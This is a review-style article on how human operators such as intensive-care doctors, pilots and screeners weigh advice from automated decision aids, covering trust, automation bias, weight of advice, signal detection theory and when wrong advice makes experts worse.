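# Decision aids for human operators in high-stakes work: when automated advice is trusted under pressure, and whom it helps

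## What decision aids do and how dependence on them is measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a warning, diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Pilots, air-defence officers and hospital doctors all use such aids. Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their blood pressure is falling. The doctor sets noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. A bedside screen then shows a recommended dose of 0.20. The doctor has about a minute to keep the first dose, take the second or choose one in between. The higher dose may be based on a pattern in the blood results that the doctor missed, or it may be wrong.

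In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors into a simulated ward, with a mannequin for the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, set doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw doses presented as an AI system's recommendations, and then set the doses again. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous. Doctors could take as long as they liked, and they changed a dose in 46% of the trials. In an earlier study with written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that 86 intensive-care doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case, with or without advice. AI advice shifted their doses of noradrenaline-type drugs by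 0.05 on average, but the shift varied widely from case to case.

### Kinds of aid

The bedside screen recommends an action. Other aids do less. A monitor alarm only warns that blood pressure has dropped, and a diagnostic aid names a likely cause, such as sepsis rather than bleeding, but leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. A system can also change the drip rate itself unless the doctor vetoes the change. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) similarly classifies automation by which of four functions a machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, or carrying the action out.

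A veto system is a borderline decision aid because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If a doctor is too distracted to respond, a veto system gives the machine's dose, whereas a recommendation leaves the doctor's own dose in place. Festor and colleagues asked about both arrangements. After setting the second dose, each doctor also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. A doctor may disagree with a recommended dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

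### Trust, dependence and their failures

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Dependence is a behaviour, the extent to which an operator's decisions follow the aid. A doctor trusts a dosing aid without depending on it if they rate it six out of seven for trustworthiness but always keep their own dose.

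Operators' trust in an aid differs from their use of it often enough that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of decisions. Lee and See point out that operators sometimes trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* (2026), a synthesis of earlier experiments, found that when people report less trust in an aid, they do not consistently use it less, and that few experimenters had measured what people do after watching an aid fail.

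Dependence on an aid that gives warnings has two parts. Compliance means acting when the aid warns, as when a pilot climbs at the sound of a collision alert. Reliance means not acting when the aid is silent, as when the pilot stops scanning the sky because no alert has sounded. (Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for any kind of dependence.) *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports a test of whether the two vary together. As a stand-in for luggage screening, sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. On trials with cues, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat" before the grid appeared. The experimenters compared each student's criterion, meaning how much evidence the student required before reporting a threat, on trials with and without cues.

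When a quarter of the red cues were false alarms, the students gave no weight to the green (no-threat) cues either, although 90% of those were correct. More errors among the green cues, however, did not change compliance with the red ones. In all four groups, the students distinguished threats from harmless images less well than they would have by following the cues and ignoring the pictures.

That last result is an example of disuse, which means giving an aid less weight than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is narrower. It means rejecting advice from a machine that one would have accepted from an equally good human adviser, so showing it requires a comparison with a human adviser. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people made forecasts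 with an algorithm's help. Those who saw the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than those who saw a human make the same mistake. The paper also describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people looking for a camouflaged soldier in photographs kept preferring their own answers to those of a more accurate aid. This preference shows disuse, but it is algorithm aversion only if people would have relied more on a human adviser with the same record. Aversion is not universal, and *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found "algorithm appreciation" in other settings.

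Automation bias is the opposite failure, and it takes two forms. An error of commission means following wrong advice when the operator's own evidence would have shown the error. In the simulated ward, one dangerous recommendation was to steeply increase noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. A doctor who accepted it would have made an error of commission, because the readings were available in the room. An error of omission means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For instance, a prescribing system fails to flag two drugs that interact, and a doctor who would otherwise have noticed the pair on the chart signs the order. An air-defence officer who acts on a false warning does not show automation bias if they have no independent view of the aircraft.

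### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure dependence on a continuous scale. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, ask for a second estimate, and calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If the doctor first chooses a dose of 0.10, sees advice of 0.20 and settles on 0.13, the weight is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, meaning the doctor moved three tenths of the way to the advice. The weight is 0 if the doctor keeps the first dose and 1 if the doctor adopts the advised one.

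Dividing the change in a decision by its initial distance from the advice matters because that distance varies. In the simulated ward, average noradrenaline doses moved by only 0.01 after safe advice and by 0.08 after dangerous advice, but the dangerous recommendations were extreme, so doses had further to move. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between the two shifts as fractions of the distance.

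The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (2012), a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia, dropped 2.33% of its answers for this reason. If the final estimate falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, the weight is below 0 or above 1. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, trivial changes produce large weights. For example, a doctor who starts at 0.10, sees advice of 0.11 and ends at 0.12 has a weight of 2.

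Experiments of this kind, most of them with human advisers, typically give a mean weight of about 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. People therefore normally discount advice from humans as well as from machines. But a mean of 0.3 may not describe any individual. If seven doctors out of ten keep 0.10 and three switch to 0.20, the mean weight is 0.3, yet no patient receives the 0.13 that this weight implies. Love and colleagues cite earlier work by Soll and Larrick, who found such a mixture, with answers clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1.

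Giving advice a high weight can be correct. The average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so a weight of 0.5 is reasonable in that case, and a better-informed adviser deserves more. Low weights are often the mistake. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice, because they favoured their own judgement even when the two track records gave them no reason to. A rise in weight is not necessarily an error either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, reports a mean weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The 28 participants relied more on the aid when hurried, but whether they made worse decisions depends on whether the advice they followed was right.

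### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

For yes-or-no decisions, a table with four cells solves this problem. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report all four numbers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 adults, none of them in the car trade, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw an AI system's verdict beside the listing, and the researchers chose listings so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. The decisions across all trials were as follows.

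| Share of all trials | Advice right (75%) | Advice wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed the advice | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Person rejected the advice | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Participants decided correctly in 63.9% of trials, either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. They would have been correct in 75% if they had always followed the aid. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and two out of three of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Many authors have names for the two kinds of error. For example, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice.

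Mishra and colleagues showed some participants only an aid's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plain display to 66.9% with the full one. That score alone would have hidden the fact that people agreed with the aid more often whether it was right or wrong. They followed right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, and rejected wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. Accuracy still rose because the aid was right three times out of four. An equal shift towards agreement would lower accuracy for any aid that is right less than about 47% of the time. Alarms for rare events can easily be right less often than that.

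Agreement also overstates dependence, because a buyer who already thinks a car is overpriced is not relying on the aid when it gives the same answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person first disagreed with the AI, and calculates how often the person then switched, separately for right and wrong advice. When first answers were not recorded, it estimates initial disagreement from a control group that worked without the aid.

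Measuring dependence is also difficult in medicine because often nobody knows the right answer. The best doses in sepsis remain uncertain, and doctors with identical information about the same simulated patient prescribed very different amounts. Festor and colleagues therefore scored only the extremes, counting gross over- or under-dosing as unsafe. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those who asked for a second opinion, but they would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The result is reassuring about dangers that most specialists can recognise, but it doesn't show how doctors would respond to moderately wrong advice.

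### Three kinds of pressure

Researchers use "pressure" to mean a shortage of time, serious consequences of an error for the patient or the operator's career, or the operator's own stress or fatigue. These conditions need not occur together. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may be exhausted but have no deadline, and a quiz contestant may have five seconds to answer with nothing at stake. The doctors in the simulated ward faced a grave decision, but with no time limit and no real patient. The doctor whose patient's blood pressure is falling has a deadline and a life at stake, and may have been working for twelve hours. An experiment that varies only one of these conditions covers only part of that doctor's situation.

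*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical crews, separates acute operational stress, the short and intense reaction during a call, from the chronic strain that builds up over a career. It also cites experiments suggesting that people follow AI advice more when they have little time to look at a case before the suggestion appears, and are less likely to follow it blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

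All this work raises two opposite worries about operators under pressure. They may follow the machine's advice because they lack the time and attention to check it, or they may ignore it and do what training has made automatic. The emergency crews called the second "falling to the level of training".

Both worries are older than modern AI. Lee and See describe pilots who did not intervene as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", terms still in use. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which designers had caused by setting alarm thresholds without considering how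 rarely the dangerous condition occurs. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

Lee and See then treated the problem as one of calibration, arguing that trust should match what the system can do and that too much or too little trust leads to bad use. Experiments with AI advisers multiplied from about 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and borrowed their basic set-up, a human judge and an adviser, from older research on advice between people. These experiments have not settled whether people rely on advice too much or too little, and a single group can do both. The car buyers, for example, followed 61% of the wrong advice they saw and rejected 28% of the right advice.

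## How advice and the operator's own evidence should be combined

The car buyers' errors do not show whether they relied on the aid too much, because they had no way to tell which advice was wrong. A fair standard can use only what an operator could know at the time, such as how accurate the aid usually is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, provides such a standard.

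### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient has sepsis. The theory treats everything the doctor has noticed (temperature, pulse, blood results) as a single reading on a scale. Patients with sepsis have higher readings on average, but readings vary within both groups, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. A reading in the overlap could come from either group.

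Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of 0, the distributions coincide and the doctor can only guess. The criterion is the reading above which the doctor says "sepsis". *Beyond detection rate* describes the four possible outcomes: a hit or a miss when the signal is present, and a false alarm or a correct rejection when it is absent.

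If half the patients have sepsis and both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion lies midway between the two averages. A doctor with a d' of 1 is then right about 69% of the time. Lowering the criterion by half a standard deviation makes the doctor say "sepsis" more often without making them better at recognising it. The hit rate rises from 69% to 84%, but the false-alarm rate also rises, from 31% to 50%.

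Researchers calculate sensitivity from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An aid with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 1 − (−1) = 2. The same formula works for an operator, an aid or the two together, so it can show whether the pair does better than either one alone.

### The best a pair can do

Take an operator with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2, and assume their evidence is independent. This means that, for patients with the same true condition, an error in one reading says nothing about the error in the other. The best possible joint sensitivity is then

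team d' = √(operator d'² + aid d'²) = √(1 + 4) = 2.24.

If the zero of each scale is midway between its two averages, a reading x from a source with sensitivity d' changes the log odds of sepsis by d' times x. Changes from independent sources add together, so when the operator's sensitivity is 1 and the aid's is 2, the best rule is to add the operator's reading to twice the aid's. The average of this sum is 5 points higher for patients with sepsis than for the others (1² + 2²). Its variance is also 5, so the two averages are 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations apart.

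With equal base rates and costs, the operator alone is right 69% of the time, the aid alone 84% and the ideal team 87%. Even with perfect weighting, then, the operator adds about three percentage points to the aid's accuracy. The exact weights matter little in this example, since weighting both readings equally gives a d' of 2.12, or 86% correct.

Most warning systems, however, give only a yes or no rather than their readings, so the operator cannot tell a borderline warning from a clear one. The operator's best response is to require less evidence of sepsis after a warning and more when no warning is given. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this can achieve. For an operator with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2, the maximum combined d' is about 2.06, or 85% correct, which is less than one percentage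 point better than the aid alone.

The gain is larger when the operator and the aid are similarly sensitive. If both have a d' of 1, a yes-or-no aid can raise their combined d' to about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid gave its full reading. With a weaker yes-or-no aid, whose d' is 0.5, the same operator reaches only 1.08.

Shared evidence reduces the gain further. A doctor and an aid that both rely on the same blood test will both be misled if the laboratory mixes up the samples. If the errors in their readings have a correlation of 0.5, the best joint d' in the example falls from 2.24 to 2.00. The ideal weight for the operator's reading is then zero, and the team does no better than the aid alone.

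Operators who do not notice the overlap can do worse than that, because they count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for how much this increases the error when people estimate a quantity. Suppose background knowledge, the operator's evidence and the aid's evidence are equally precise, and that background knowledge alone gives an average squared error of 1. Adding the operator's own evidence cuts the error to 0.50, and adding independent advice cuts it to 0.33. But if the aid uses only the evidence the operator already has, an operator who takes its agreement as confirmation ends up with an error of 0.56, which is worse than the 0.50 without advice.

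*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to decisions between categories. In its model, an ideal team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone, unless the AI's evidence already contains the human's, when the team only matches the AI. If people neglect the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. In simulations, the paper's remedy, a rule that calibrates trust, recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with the stronger of two language models from 2024 and almost nothing with the weaker one.

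### False alarms and the cost of a miss

So far we have assumed that signals are as common as non-signals and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Neither assumption is likely to hold in high-stakes work. Suppose an aid catches 95% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others, but only 1 case in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 cases, it would on average catch 95 of the 100 real ones and give 495 false alarms.

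| | Real cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid warns | 95 | 495 |
| Aid is silent | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings, about 16%, are correct. The aid distinguishes real cases from harmless ones very well, with a d' of about 3.3, but most of its warnings are false because there are 99 harmless cases for every real one. Reliability, the share of all cases in which the advice is correct, is a poor guide here because this aid scores 95%, while a broken aid that never warned would score 99%.

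Whether to act on a 16% chance depends on the costs. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If the probability of a real case is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and not acting has an expected cost of p × 100. Acting is cheaper whenever

p > 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%.

A warning that is right 16% of the time is far above that threshold. Acting on every warning leads to a loss of 995 units over the 10,000 cases, 495 from the false alarms and 500 from the five misses. Never acting loses 10,000 units, and acting in every case loses 9,900. Ignoring the warnings would therefore be a mistake, even though five out of six are false.

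The operator's own evidence can change the decision, but it has to be strong. After a warning, the odds of a real case are about 19 times the odds that justify acting, so the operator should dismiss the warning only on evidence at least 19 times as likely in a harmless case as in a real one. An operator with a d' of 1 would see evidence that strong in fewer than 1% of false alarms, and so should almost always comply. An operator with a d' of 3 could correctly dismiss about 70% of false alarms.

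Ignoring warnings is sometimes correct. If the same aid watched for an event that occurred once in 10,000 cases, only about 0.2% of its warnings would be right, which is below the 1% threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 100, acting on a warning alone is not worthwhile if a miss is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. False alarms may also do more harm than designers assume, for example if each one takes a nurse away from another patient.

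Meyer and Kuchar assume that each kind of error is as bad for the operator as for the organisation. This is not so when operators expect more blame for one kind of error than the other. Even when experimenters set the penalties in points or money, people tend to adjust their criterion too little. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter that stands for the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar list examples from military target detection, factory inspection and the reading of dental X-rays.

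### What warnings and silence each deserve

In the table above, the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are correct) is 16%, and the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct) is 99.95%. Wiczorek and colleagues explain that an ideal operator's compliance would depend only on the first figure and their reliance only on the second. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still deserve full confidence when it is silent. Setting a detector to go off more easily makes its silence more trustworthy, because it misses fewer fires.

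People do not keep compliance (acting on a warning) separate from reliance (taking no action when there is no warning). In experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms lowered both, while misses lowered only reliance. But each aid they tested made only one kind of error, which might have produced this asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore gave students cues that made both kinds of error, and the asymmetry remained.

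One proposed explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. This fits the experiment poorly, because the students saw a coloured cue on every aided trial and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Another is that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves. The scoring gave the students no reason for such a fear, since either error lost them ten points. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

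This asymmetry works against a common approach to safety. Designers who set an aid to warn at the slightest sign of danger accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Fewer misses make the aid's silence more reliable, but operators who lose trust in the aid because of the false alarms will also stop relying on its silence.

### How a useful aid can lower performance

Receiving advice can leave real operators worse off, unlike an ideal operator, who could always ignore it. Meyer and Kuchar modelled this by comparing how far an operator's criterion shifts when there is a warning, rather than none, with how far it should shift.

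Suppose the operator is the better detector, with a d' of 2 against the aid's 1. Alone, the operator is right 84% of the time, and ideal use of the aid raises that to 86%. If the operator's criterion moves three times as far as it should, accuracy drops to 81%, which is worse than working without the aid. Giving a weak aid too little weight is much less harmful, because the operator only misses out on a small gain.

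When the aid is the better detector, the danger is instead that the operator gives its advice too little weight. In the earlier example, with an operator at 1 and an aid at 2, an operator whose criterion moves half as far as it should is right 82% of the time, which is much better than the operator's 69% alone but worse than the aid's 84% alone. Meyer and Kuchar found that this kind of loss is most likely when one of the two is much better than the other, which is also when an ideal combination would help least.

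People adjust their judgments in response to advice by about half the ideal amount. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, recruited 113 people at an Australian university for three experiments. Participants judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue, with or without a simulated aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and gave them feedback after every trial.

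Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by copying the aid, and about 95% by ideally combining its yes-or-no verdicts with their own evidence. They shifted their criteria in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence. In theory this allowed still better decisions, but participants were no more accurate than with plain verdicts. They had not learned how the aid's numbers were distributed, so they would have found it difficult to weight them ideally, but even a crude rule of deferring only to high numbers could have helped. Awarding points for correct answers did not clearly help either. In practice, then, people may decide no better with an aid that shows graded evidence than with one that gives only verdicts.

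The shortfall can be larger in tasks that resemble real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They performed most like someone who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, which gives an accuracy midway between the person's unaided accuracy and the aid's. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid when people compared pairs of faces.

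These results may arise because operators move their criterion too little on every trial, or because they defer completely to the aid on some trials and ignore it on others. The difference matters because operators who move their criterion too little override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while those who sometimes ignore the aid may override it even when their evidence is weak. Both explanations fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about equally well. In two experiments with numerical readings, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues found that a mixture of the two fitted best (*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, 2023).

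Operators who struggle to tell good advice from bad can still do well if the aid is accurate enough. *Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection to measure how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how readily they accept it. It compares advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In its model, people who could barely tell good advice from bad could still beat that arrangement by accepting most of what a more accurate AI recommended. With the operator and aid used above, which are 69% and 84% accurate, the tie-breaking arrangement is about 84% accurate, no better than the aid alone.

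### Better aids and harder tasks

The evidence suggests that people discount advice from better aids by a larger fraction than advice from poor ones. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared simulated aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's decisions. But people came close to making ideal use only of the worst aid, because ideal use meant nearly ignoring it.

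*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difficulty of the operator's own task has a similar effect. The 127 adult participants performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Different participants received easier or harder tasks and more or less reliable aids. In every condition, people used the aid less well than they could have and lost substantial accuracy as a result. Their performance was furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

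The study's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, sets out a method for calculating ideal performance that helps to explain both results. The ideal criterion after a verdict equals the logarithm of the odds against a signal, divided by the operator's own d'. With equal base rates, a warning from an aid that is right 60% of the time makes the odds of a signal 1.5 to 1, while a warning from one that is right 96% of the time makes them 24 to 1. For an operator with a d' of 1, the criterion should ideally move 0.4 standard deviations after the first warning and 3.2 after the second. A harder task also calls for a larger movement, because it lowers the operator's d'. Operators who move their criterion by a similar amount in every situation will therefore fall furthest short of ideal performance when the aid is excellent or their own evidence is poor.

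A result from the same year seems to point the other way. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had two groups of 36 students in Taiwan classify shapes as circles or ellipses as fast as they could. A cartoon figure suggested an answer, which was right 82% or 50% of the time depending on the figure. In the first experiment, the students used the advice more efficiently on the hard shapes than on the easy ones. In the second, the more reliable figure increased accuracy on the hard shapes but made no significant difference on the easy ones.

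The two studies define "efficiency" differently. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues measured how close people came to the best possible decisions with the aid. Zhang and colleagues compared the speed of correct answers with and without it. They took the logarithm of the share of answers given by a certain time, then divided its value without the aid by its value with the aid. A ratio above 1 means that the aid made people faster. An aid can help more on a hard task than on an easy one and still leave more of its potential unused, because there is more to gain on the hard task.

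Correct advice did not significantly change the students' overall efficiency, but wrong advice reduced it on easy shapes in the first experiment and on all shapes in the second, where the different aids appeared in random order. The first experiment probably understates the harm because the researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on hard shapes. The researchers concluded that these students had not engaged with the task, but the students may instead have been those who depended most on the aid.

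Nearly all these experiments used students or volunteers making hundreds of simple judgements, and almost all found that people gave good advice too little weight. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which teams also did worse than the aid alone under time pressure. Unlike a student looking at orange and blue dots, an expert may know when the aid is likely to fail. Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid that does not improve detection may still be worth installing if it saves effort the operator needs for something else.

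## What right and wrong advice do to expert performance

In *Why some decision aids work and others do not*, LeMay and Wild (1988) describe a computer aid that did not improve expert operators' performance, and they explore four possible reasons. The computer's statistical model may have suited the problem less well than the operators' own way of thinking about it, and the data suggested that it did. The aid may have offered nothing that operators did not already know from experience. It may have strengthened their biases, since people can give a computer's answer more credit than it deserves. Or it may have produced so many possibilities that the operators ignored most of them.

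The same average result can therefore come from very different behaviour. The operators may have ignored the aid or already known what it showed, so it changed none of their decisions. Or they may have trusted it too much, improving some decisions and making just as many others worse. Scoring right and wrong advice separately, as in the car-price experiment, would show which happened.

### The break-even point

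Suppose an aid has reliability r. When its advice is right, it raises the operator's accuracy by G points above what the operator would have scored on those cases alone. When it is wrong, it lowers accuracy by L points. The net effect is

net effect = rG − (1 − r)L,

which is zero when

r = L / (G + L).

For example, an expert might be right 90% of the time alone, 100% of the time with right advice and 60% of the time with wrong advice. Right advice adds 10 points to this expert's accuracy and wrong advice takes away 30, so the aid must be right 75% of the time (30/40) to break even. An aid that is right 80% of the time raises the expert's accuracy by two points, and one that is right 70% of the time lowers it by two.

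Experts have less to gain from advice than novices and more to lose. This expert is wrong in 10% of cases, so right advice can add at most 10 points, while wrong advice could take away up to 90. If the expert followed all advice, the break-even point would be 90%, the same as the expert's own accuracy. Following a random half of the advice would halve both the gain and the loss, so the break-even point would stay at 90%. It falls only if the expert follows wrong advice less often than right advice. In the example with a break-even point of 75%, wrong advice misleads the expert in only a third of the cases they would have got right alone.

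The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If the errors that an aid causes are twice as harmful as the ones it prevents, the loss counts double and the break-even point in the example rises from 75% to 60/70, or 86%. If they are half as harmful, it falls to 60%. A dosing aid that usually corrects slight underdoses but occasionally leads a doctor to give a massive overdose therefore needs to be more reliable than it would if all errors were equally harmful.

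Some evaluations measure only the gain. In *In vitro evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support system*, Vogel, Neumann and colleagues (2023) asked 11 final-year medical students and 3 residents to lead a trauma team treating a mannequin with several severe injuries. Each person led the team first unaided, then with a different patient and a tablet program that gave recommendations based on treatment guidelines. They completed an average of 6.6 of 12 critical tasks without the program and 11.6 with it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the unaided run always came first. The tasks also came from the same guidelines as the program's recommendations. The experiment shows that inexperienced doctors can gain a great deal from correct advice, but it does not estimate L.

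### Pilots in icing conditions

An experiment with pilots measured both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) stall, which means it abruptly loses lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps. These responses are nearly opposite, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the problem worse.

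In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tailplane and four involved no ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

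Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without a display, 18% with accurate information from a display, and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues do not say whether these figures come from one display or from both together. Accurate information thus lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points and inaccurate information raised it by about 59, so a display would have to be accurate 83% of the time to break even. At the actual reliability of 70%, the overall stall rate would be about 39%, so these pilots would have stalled less often with no display. With only nine pilots in each group, the exact break-even point is uncertain, but inaccurate information did so much more harm than accurate information did good that 70% was probably too low.

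The loss may be large partly because pilots have little evidence of their own about icing. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots by the same research programme, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see every surface, especially the tailplane. The simulator did reproduce the shaking of the airframe or controls that comes with icing, so pilots had some sign that the display might be wrong, but they would have had to interpret it while flying an approach.

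In their fuller account of the experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) report that wrong information did more harm when it came as a command rather than a status display, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A command saves time because the pilot does not have to work out how to respond to the diagnosis, but while working that out the pilot might have noticed that the diagnosis did not fit. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

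Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. This advice is hard to apply to the case they studied, because a stall during a landing approach is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal.

### The cost of considering advice

An expert who could recognise wrong advice would keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, calculated how good at this a person has to be. In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user is right 60% of the time alone. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the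 problem and is right only 40% of the time. The overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55.

The user would have done better by ignoring the aid (60%) and better still by always obeying it (70%).

If the user accepts 70% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the aid alone. Users do better if they first predict whether they can solve the problem themselves, and accept the aid's answer whenever they expect to fail. If these predictions are correct 70% of the time, users will be right 74% of the time, more often than either the user or the aid alone. Lehner and colleagues assume here that the prediction takes no time and that the aid is equally accurate on problems the user could and could not solve.

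As in the signal detection examples, shared mistakes reduce the benefit. Suppose considering advice takes no time, so users are still right 60% of the time after rejecting it, and they again accept 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. If their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they are right 74% of the time. If the aid can already solve every problem they can, they are right only 67% of the time, because when they correctly reject its advice, they don't know the right answer either. Lehner and colleagues therefore question designing aids to imitate human experts.

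They also argue that designers should assume users cannot tell right advice from wrong unless there is specific evidence that they can. If users could tell, they say, the less accurate problem solver would outperform the more accurate one before even working on the problem. This assumption is too pessimistic for some tasks, because recognising a bad answer can be much easier than finding a good one. A doctor may be unsure of the best dose of a drug but still know that a certain dose would be dangerous.

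### Doctors who rejected bad advice

The simulated intensive-care ward described earlier tested this ability. The doctors would have let through 71% of the safe recommendations but only 17% of the unsafe ones, a d' of about 1.5. They distinguished right advice from wrong better than the user in Lehner and colleagues' example who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice.

The design of the experiment helped the doctors. They chose their own dose first and rated their confidence in it. The researchers also told them that the AI system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, because the unsafe doses were extreme, doctors may have seemed better at stopping unsafe advice than they would have otherwise.

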